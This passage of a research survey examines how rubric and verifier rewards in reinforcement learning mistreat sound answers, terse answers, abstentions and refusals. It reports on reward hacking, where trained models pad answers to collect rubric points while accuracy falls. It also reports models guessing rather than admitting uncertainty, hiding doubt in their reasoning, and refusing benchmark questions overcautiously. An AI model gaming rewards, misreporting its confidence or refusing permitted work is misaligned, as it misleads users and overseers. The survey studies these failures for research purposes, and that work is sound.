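| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | Yes | Yes |
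| Total | 22 | 14 (64%) | 17 (77%) |

The rubric also has a one-point penalty for ignoring the risk of overcorrection, which both responses avoid. The response with the wrong dose scores higher, so in a GRPO group containing only these two kinds of response, training would make the correct one rarer. Using a different formula loses 8 of the 22 points because two criteria depend on that choice. The weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training also put the response with the wrong dose ahead, by 81% to 68%.

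### Misread criteria and unnecessary criteria

A judge that applied this rubric perfectly would still give the sound answer 14 out of 22, because the fault is in the criteria. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion unfair if an answer can satisfy the intent of the task and still fail the criterion. The judge can also misread a reasonable criterion, for example by failing a response that recommends "three 50 mEq ampoules" because the number 150 never appears. A better judge would correct that mistake, but the rubric would still require one formula until someone changed it or allowed the judge to depart from it.

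*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured judges' errors by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. The judges graded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

| Judge and subject | Agrees with the panel | Credits a criterion the panel rejects | Rejects a criterion the panel credits |
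|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to about 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. The share of met criteria that the judge rejected must be higher than the false-negative column shows. If the responses met about 30% of the criteria, which roughly fits the paper's figures for an untrained model, GPT-4o-mini rejected about 23% of the met criteria in medicine and 15% in science. For GPT-OSS-120B, the estimates are 11% and 8%. The panel can also be wrong, though it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

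Wrong credit was more common than wrong rejection, and it grew during training with the weaker judge. The share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% at the first checkpoint to 65% at the end in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Clearer instructions can prevent some misreadings. Under the judge prompt in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a response doesn't need to contain every example that a criterion introduces with "such as" or "including". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a criterion's wording predicts the judge's verdict better than chance, even without the response. That could reflect bias in the judge, but some criteria are also harder to meet than others.

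### Points for including things

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that require the response to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that forbid something or require the judge to check whether a claim is true had 8.6%.

Rubrics written by people favor inclusion less heavily. In HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, 76.1% of the weight is for inclusion by the same classification. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counted criteria instead of weights in a large part of HealthBench and found that 28,962 of 41,180 (70%) described content an answer should show.

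This imbalance puts unforeseen answers at a disadvantage. A sound answer that takes another route will seldom break a criterion about what to avoid, since those mostly describe faults, but it can easily miss a criterion about what to include if the rubric's author took that content from the expected answer. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes the training of a medical model, reports that the starting model lost points on HealthBench mainly by omitting required content rather than through penalties. It does not report how much of that content the patients needed. Short answers also risk omitting required content, and clinicians tend to write them. In *WHBench* (2026), experts' answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical model answers.

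In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

Using a better judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. After training in medicine with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three panel models compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric but the original on 78.4% when not, so the two rankings conflicted on at least 64% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The loss of overall quality was at least twice as large with the weaker judge.

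Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence on the cause correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested the incentive more directly. It edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate what trained models do, and recorded how the rubric reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
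| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about a point, so the last three changes are within the judge's noise. A response could therefore drop its most important advice, name one more item, and earn a much higher reward.

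The same study then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on such rewards. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the advice to seek care. The harm depends on the subject, however, since judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in creative writing and general dialogue.

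### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for a missed decision by meeting easy, minor criteria. Its remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group adds its weight to the score only if the response meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. The full method reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and raised the score on case-specific criteria to 35.0.

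An unforeseen answer that fails one unnecessary criterion can lose the credit for everything grouped with it, so the effect of grouping depends on which criteria share a group. In the bicarbonate example, suppose the formula and its arithmetic form one group, the dose and the safety criteria a second, and the two criteria about the patient's data a third. If the overcorrection penalty is counted as a one-point criterion that both responses meet, the sound answer now gets 15 of 23 points and the response with the wrong dose gets 13. If the dose is moved into the first group, both responses get 10, because each fails part of that group.

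*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for tasks that involve images, giving zero reward to any response that fails an essential criterion. The bicarbonate rubric labels both the formula and the dose essential, so both responses would get zero under this rule. Yu and colleagues audited their system mainly for wrong credit, so it is unclear how many good answers the rule rejects.

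A looser approach shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one overall score. The judge can then avoid penalizing an answer for using another formula, but the score no longer shows which criteria lowered it. Gunjal and colleagues found that this version performed best overall and that fixed weighted sums were brittle. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scoring the rubric as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the loss, slightly more than grouping did.

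### Tests of how rigid rubrics are

Law is a good field for testing how graders treat unforeseen answers, because legal questions often have several defensible ones. Under German law, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviewed automatic graders of legal writing and found none that researchers had tested with such alternative solutions.

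The disagreement over other lines of reasoning comes from BenGER, a benchmark that Nagl discusses. Its judge compared each solution with a reference solution on ten general criteria. The judge had trouble with alternative reasoning even though its grades correlated well with the average of three human graders (0.76). Nagl does not give an error rate for solutions that used such reasoning. The judge had no case-specific rubric, so the result shows the effect of a reference solution more than that of a task-specific checklist.

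Even a tolerant judge cannot score some alternative answers fairly. In one of Nagl's examples, question A is worth four points and determines whether question B, worth six, arises. A candidate who gives a defensible "no" to A never reaches B. Scoring the answer out of ten penalises a legitimate solution, while scoring it out of four can give full marks for much less work. The examiner has to write a separate path through the rubric for such answers, with comparable chances to earn points.

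Hasanbeig and colleagues measured wrong rejections in spreadsheet tasks. A rubric that a model wrote from the task and the source workbook rejected about five (2.6%) of 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted. RubricCraft, which revises a rubric after applying it to attempted solutions, rejected none. Both figures are weak evidence of how rubrics treat unforeseen answers, because the checker accepts an output only if every target cell matches a reference workbook.

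RubricCraft accepted some rubrics after seeing one model's attempt, then revised them after seeing attempts by three different models. In an audit of 19 of these revisions, AI reviewers judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. The reference workbook itself was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. If several unrelated models fail the same criterion, the criterion may therefore be at fault. But models can also share a mistake, and one harmful revision made the rubric accept an error that all three had made.

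A score also depends on which rubric a developer uses. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) generated three rubrics for each coding task and had a judge score the same patches five times with each one. Average scores varied about four times as much between rubrics (standard deviation 0.081) as repeated scores did with the same rubric (0.020).

Experts usually accept each other's criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for finance and law, they agreed 93.9% of the time on whether a criterion was valid. But a good answer doesn't always have to meet every valid criterion. A doctor could accept the base-deficit formula as correct and still use another. Experts do disagree about whether a particular response meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that this disagreement depends mostly on the individual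 case. Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect.

### Why developers use rubrics anyway

Grading with a rubric often works better than asking a judge for one overall score without one. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on HealthBench prompts with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

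| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues found that generating rubrics from a reference answer improved them on average, even though it can tie the criteria to one line of reasoning. They did not report separate results for unusual answers. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them. However, training with rubrics also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a relative improvement of up to 7% over training on one overall score.

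*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason for the advantage. Without a rubric, judges gave nearly every answer the same mark, which would leave GRPO little to learn from. But a detailed checklist may not be necessary. On the five questions that best separated the writers, judges given only the official answer had a reliability of 0.888 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.880 for judges given the full rubric.

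A poor rubric can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which model-generated rubrics with no quality control lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of judge models, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

Even rubrics written by experts can miss much of what makes an answer good. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess model-written answers to 30 legal tasks, with the answers written at three intended levels of quality. Rankings from the lawyers' pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while rankings from expert-written rubrics had a correlation of 0.150. Individual criteria gave both answers the same score in about three-quarters of the comparisons between quality levels.

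Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may recognise qualities such as persuasive force that are hard to list in advance. Length is another explanation, because the better answers were usually longer. In a follow-up that reversed which answer was longer, about two-thirds of the preference for better answers was associated with length. The rubrics may also have measured qualities other than the ones the experiment varied.

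### Rubrics that leave room for other answers

Some benchmarks include instructions for grading good answers that don't match the reference or rubric. *PHYRD* (2026), a theoretical physics benchmark, requires an answer to meet the public question's demands but not to reproduce each step of the reference. Graders accept other valid derivations, and if an answer conflicts with the reference, they check both. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), if a rubric demands something the task never authorised, graders must report this as a fault in the rubric. Proof judges can have similar instructions, as in *QED-Nano*.

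Developers can also remove unnecessary criteria before training. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model that writes the rubric to avoid criteria too specific to one approach, and discards any criterion that a weak model's responses meet clearly more often than a strong model's. Rubricon's scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the next-best generator's did, and training on its rubrics led to a 4.5% better HealthBench result. These gains come from the whole system, so they do not show how well it protects unusual answers. If the strong model usually uses the base-deficit formula and the weak one does not, the comparison would keep a criterion that requires the formula.

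*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests whether a criterion is necessary by editing answers. In one example, the question is which of four numbers is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing the steps from an answer made it worse, but this did not show that two steps were necessary, because the edit also removed the only justification. Splitting another answer's one-step justification into two steps did not improve it, so the method rejected the criterion. The same test could show whether adding the expected formula improves a bicarbonate answer that already reaches the right dose by another route.

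Adaptive methods change the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria by comparing pairs of responses, so a rubric can start to reward a merit that its author overlooked. But adding criteria does not remove unnecessary ones already in the rubric.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric. The judge separately scores whether a response satisfies a criterion, contains the required content and supports that content with evidence, then uses the lowest score. After each stage, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. It also rewrites unclear criteria, but keeps a new wording only if it preserves the original requirement and brings verdicts closer to those of a reference panel.

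On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, MetaRubric raised three small models' accuracy by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. Its lead over the best of three other training algorithms was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once. For the smallest Qwen model, MetaRubric revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria at least once. Training a new model on the final rubric alone recovered only 5% of the gain on HealthBench's hard questions, perhaps because the revisions had followed the first model's errors as they changed.

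Fan and Yoon designed MetaRubric to stop judges from crediting content that a response lacks, so it may do little for good answers that a rubric wrongly fails. Its revisions must preserve the original requirement, so a revised criterion would still demand the base-deficit formula, but in clearer words. If many sound answers kept failing that criterion, MetaRubric could even give it more weight.

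## What happens to terse answers, refusals and "I don't know"?

A grader that returns only 1 or 0 gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Training on those scores makes models say "I don't know" less often, even when a question has no answer. Scoring "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer makes models say it more often again, but can also make them refuse questions they could have answered. The evidence on short answers is less direct because most of it comes from judge models that compare finished responses.

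### Length preferences of judge models

Response length doesn't affect an answer checker that reads only the final answer, but it can sway a judge model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, one answer was a padded version of the other, so a model judging only quality would call a tie or slightly favour the original. In the second, one answer was complete and the other was cut short, so the longer one was better. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred the padded answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. A Claude model slightly preferred the originals (−0.12). All four chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so even the three that favoured padding could recognise real completeness.

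People also prefer longer answers. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length preference of 12.9% in human graders and 17.3% in model judges. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes two ways to correct for length. One removes the estimated effect of length from a model's win rate, which brought rankings closer to those from human votes. The other compares each response with a reference of similar length.

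A preference for longer answers may matter less for ranking models than for training them. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that judges of spoken answers preferred the longer of two equally rated answers, but this barely changed the ranking of systems. Only about a fifth of the pairs were rated equally, and the preference did not favour any particular system.

GRPO compares responses from the same policy to the same prompt, which are often close in quality. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good answers, giving the four long ones 0.82 and the four short ones 0.80. GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so the long answers get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, the same as if the long answers had all been right and the short ones all wrong.

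Responses grew longer when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with rubrics, but most of the rubric weight rewarded including content. The growth could therefore have come from the criteria, the judge's bias toward longer responses, or both.

### Correct reasoning cut off at the token limit

A response can also lose its reward by being too long. Training runs limit the number of tokens, and a response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer to grade. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, points out that the usual penalty for such responses can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Its first remedy was to mask these responses so that they no longer contributed to the update. This made training more stable and improved accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

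DAPO's second remedy is a penalty that grows as a response nears the limit. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the reward falls by

λ · max(0, (length − safe length) / (limit − safe length))

With λ = 1, a safe length of 12,000 tokens and a limit of 16,000, a correct response of 14,000 tokens receives a reward of 0.5. This gives the policy a training signal before its responses reach the limit, but a correct response still receives a lower reward for being long.

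Later tests of masking had mixed results. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a clear benefit with a limit of 8,000 tokens but little with 20,000, where masking made responses longer. It suggests that at the higher limit, most of the masked responses were unproductive anyway. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither masking nor the gradual penalty helped a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. Masking produced the longest responses, probably because running past the limit no longer carried a penalty.

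The most serious failure occurred with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward for each prompt. When *EasyPPO* (2026) masked truncated responses for both the policy and the critic, the share of truncated responses approached 100%. Suppose half of all responses finish and 80% of those are correct. The average reward is 0.4, but a critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.8. Finished responses then have an average advantage of zero, so training doesn't push the policy to finish. A critic trained on every response predicts 0.4, which gives finished responses an average advantage of +0.4. Masking for the policy alone worked better, but truncation still spiked and reward dropped during training.

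### Why a 0/1 grader makes guessing pay

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Under a 0/1 grader, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" if the guess has any chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about 1/365, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

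In a GRPO group, if one response is a lucky guess, "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as the wrong answers. If no guess is right, every advantage is zero. The reward can therefore make "I don't know" less likely but never more likely.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p should answer if

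p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which means p > λ/(1 + λ)

For the model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty must be λ = t/(1 − t). The table shows the expected score for answering at two levels of confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering at 60% confidence | Answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
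| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues' paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.

Whether a zero for "I don't know" is a grading error depends on the question. If the question has no answer, "I don't know" is correct and the zero is a false negative. If the question has an answer that the model is unsure of, the zero is not a false negative, but it still encourages the model to guess rather than admit uncertainty. Declining a harmful request is a different case because the model may know the answer.

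### Unanswerable questions

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how ordinary training affects refusals of unanswerable questions. They trained four small models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, telling them to put "I don't know" in the answer box if they did not know. Because every problem had an answer, that response never earned a reward. On unanswerable word problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

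OpenAI's o3-mini made training problems unanswerable by removing or blurring a necessary fact. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the solver must identify it from the average of the rest. In the original, the numbers started at 1. Without that fact, several answers are possible, but a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

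Shi, Zhao and Song then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table shows the results for the same Qwen model.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Refusals, altered competition problems | 2% | 90% |
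| Accuracy, grade-school problems | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy, AMC competition problems | 57% | 50% |

The 99% score could partly reflect a tendency to refuse all factual questions, because the tests included no answerable ones. A model that refused every factual question would score 100%. The measure also counts only the phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so it misses responses that explain in other words why the problem has no solution.

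The remedy also introduces some wrong rejections. In a manual check, about 13% of the problems o3-mini had altered were not properly unanswerable. If an altered problem still has an answer, training rewards "I don't know" and gives the correct answer zero. When altered problems make up 10% of the training set, this could affect up to about 1.3% of the set. Adding more unanswerable problems led to more refusals but lower accuracy. When they made up half the training set, a Llama model's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

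*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention more broadly, to include asking for clarification, stating a caveat or pointing out a false premise. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. For example, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, and did worse even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but don't say so. A grader that reads only the final answer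 would not reward the doubt in the reasoning.

Both reasoning models behind the 24% figure had learned by imitating reasoning that other models wrote, so the figure doesn't directly measure the effect of RLVR. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse at the RLVR stage in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models could be grading errors.

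### Current models

More recent models still often guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that tests both whether models know facts and whether they abstain when they don't. It gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an overall score of only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrong and abstained on 6%. In a later ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 had 68% accuracy and a score of 46, so it answered 22% wrong and abstained on 10%. When Fable 5.1 did not give the correct answer, it still guessed more than two-thirds of the time.

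These figures don't show how much of the guessing comes from training with 0/1 graders, because models also differ in their knowledge and their other training. The instructions also affect how often models guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models fabricated 33.6% of their answers overall, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recognised at least 96% of the invented species as unknown, so strong reasoning models can abstain reliably when the prompt offers a clear way to do so.

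### Rewards with a third value

The simplest way to stop a grader from punishing honesty is to give abstention its own reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. They trained models with GRPO on one set of factual questions and tested them on four sets. The table shows average results, with the abstention rate calculated from the other two figures.

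| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | Before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, no documents | Two-valued | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, no documents | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama, with retrieved documents | Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama, with retrieved documents | Two-valued | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
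| Llama, with retrieved documents | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-valued reward nearly eliminated abstention. With the three-valued reward, the Qwen model gave fewer correct answers than before training, and about a third fewer than with the two-valued reward. But it avoided almost six wrong answers for each correct one it lost. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which the three-valued reward is meant to discourage, so not all of the loss is over-abstention.

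Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a and an answer is correct with probability p, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > a, so the threshold for p is (1 + a)/2. They tested three values of a on the Llama model with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
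| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0 to +0.5 lowered the share of correct answers by 6.1 points and the share of wrong answers by only 3.6. Wei and colleagues concluded that zero gives the best balance, but they measured balance by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which is also how the zero setting scores answers. A hospital that gave wrong answers three times the weight of correct ones would prefer the +0.5 setting.

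### When abstention takes over

A three-valued reward can also teach a model to refuse almost everything. *KARL* (2026) observed this early in training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On hard questions, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining gets a positive advantage. Once the model abstains in every rollout, all the rewards are equal and it stops learning, even on questions it could answer.

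In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why a model that learns to abstain may not recover. Their theory applies when answering every question would lose points on average and the model's decisions to answer depend on shared parameters. Lowering the answer rate on hard questions then lowers it on easy ones too. As the probability of answering approaches zero, so do the reward gradient and the gradient of the KL penalty, which would otherwise pull the model back towards its starting point. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like an improvement. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve after only ten updates.

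Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel the size of the penalty the designer chose for wrong answers. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, and seven of eight rollouts abstain while one answers. The answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In such groups, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, instead of the intended 82%.

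One proposed remedy is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence c. The model earns a reward for correctness and a second reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second reward is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being correct. Training never rewards refusals. Instead, the developer can hide answers whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold.

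Other methods keep abstention as an option but adjust its reward. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the other rollouts for the same question to estimate how confident the model should be. It beat a fixed three-valued reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, though it didn't lose accuracy. *CalibraRL* (2026) also sets the abstention reward from the correct and wrong answers in the group of rollouts, and adds a penalty for misplaced confidence.

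*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty trains a model for only one threshold. A medical service may need a higher threshold than a quiz app, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and penalty in the prompt. They want existing benchmarks to do the same, since nine of the ten they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls tests that state their scoring rules in this way "open-rubric" evaluations.

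However, models don't necessarily follow a stated rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews one test in which abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty, and another in which the reward for abstaining had far more influence than the penalty for errors. Even after reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt, the threshold had little effect on one model's decisions.

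### Declining harmful requests

A grader that measures only helpfulness will give a low score to a response that declines a dangerous request. If another rollout complies and scores higher, GRPO makes the refusal less likely. The three-valued reward does not solve this problem because it gives correct answers the highest score, including correct instructions for making a poison, which are worse than no instructions. The grader needs information about which requests the model should decline, just as Shi, Zhao and Song's reward needed information about which problems had no answer.

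The evidence on how graders treat these refusals comes from evaluation, where the effect on scores can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests of Claude Fable 5 by the company Vals AI. When the model refused a question, Vals AI by default passed it to Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two models' combined score was 93.18%, the second-highest. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56%, in 94th place. Given the kind of questions in the benchmark, many of these refusals were probably overcautious. But training on scores that count refusals as failures would discourage refusals in general, including those of dangerous requests on the same subjects.

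## Do wrong rejections lower final performance or only slow training?

In most published comparisons, a model trained with a grader that wrongly rejects answers ends up less accurate than one trained with a better grader. With ordinary checkers, the loss is about two to four points. Whether longer training would recover it probably depends on which answers the grader rejects. Random rejections leave some training signal on every problem, so they should mostly just slow training. If the grader always rejects the correct answer to a question, the model gets no reward for solving it, however long training lasts.

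Five sets of experiments address this question most directly. Rad and colleagues predicted that random errors change only the speed of learning, and tested this on programming problems. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also flipped grades at random. Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues trained models with real mathematics checkers alone and with the same checkers backed up by a judge model. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computing power makes up for deliberately added errors.

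| Experiment | Model and task | Errors | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python problems | Random, 70% of correct programs rejected | 1,410 steps | 16.0%, against 20.8% without errors |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, short Python exercises | Random, all grades in a group reversed 20% of the time | About 260 steps | Less than 1 point lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Those of a rule-based checker | 12 passes over 5,000 problems | 51.8%, against 54.5% with a judge as backup |
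| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Those of a rule-based checker | Several hundred steps | 55.0%, against 57.3% with a judge as backup |
| *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* | Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, grade-school word problems | Injected, in both directions | Varying numbers of rollouts | Extra rollouts did not close the gap |

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues trained on about 10,000 problems with GRPO, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times and tested the models on 594 other problems with an accurate grader. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

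| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

A grader that rejected 70% of correct programs still produced 40% of the normal improvement. Whenever J was positive, accuracy rose throughout the run, which fits the prediction that all these runs would eventually reach the same level. But every run with grading errors finished below the run without them, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer training would lead.

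Plesner and colleagues found smaller losses. They trained on 374 exercises with three tests each, using 16 rollouts and no KL penalty, and scored models mainly by the share of tests passed. Reversing every grade in a group 20% of the time lowered the score by less than a point, and doing so 30% of the time lowered it by about two. At 40%, the best score reached during training was eight points lower. These estimates are uncertain because there were only 90 evaluation exercises and three to six runs per setting. The 95% confidence interval at the 20% rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

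Errors lowered the best score more when they affected individual programs than when they affected whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups lowered it by 0.9 points, reversing all the test results of individual programs by 3.6, and reversing single test results by 4.6. The last two figures come from two runs each.

Reversing every grade in a group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens 20% of the time, four updates in five push in the right direction and one in the wrong direction, so on average 60% of the normal push remains. Errors on individual programs also change how the programs in a group rank against each other. If all 16 rollouts are correct, reversing every grade has no effect, but rejecting just one penalises that rollout heavily.

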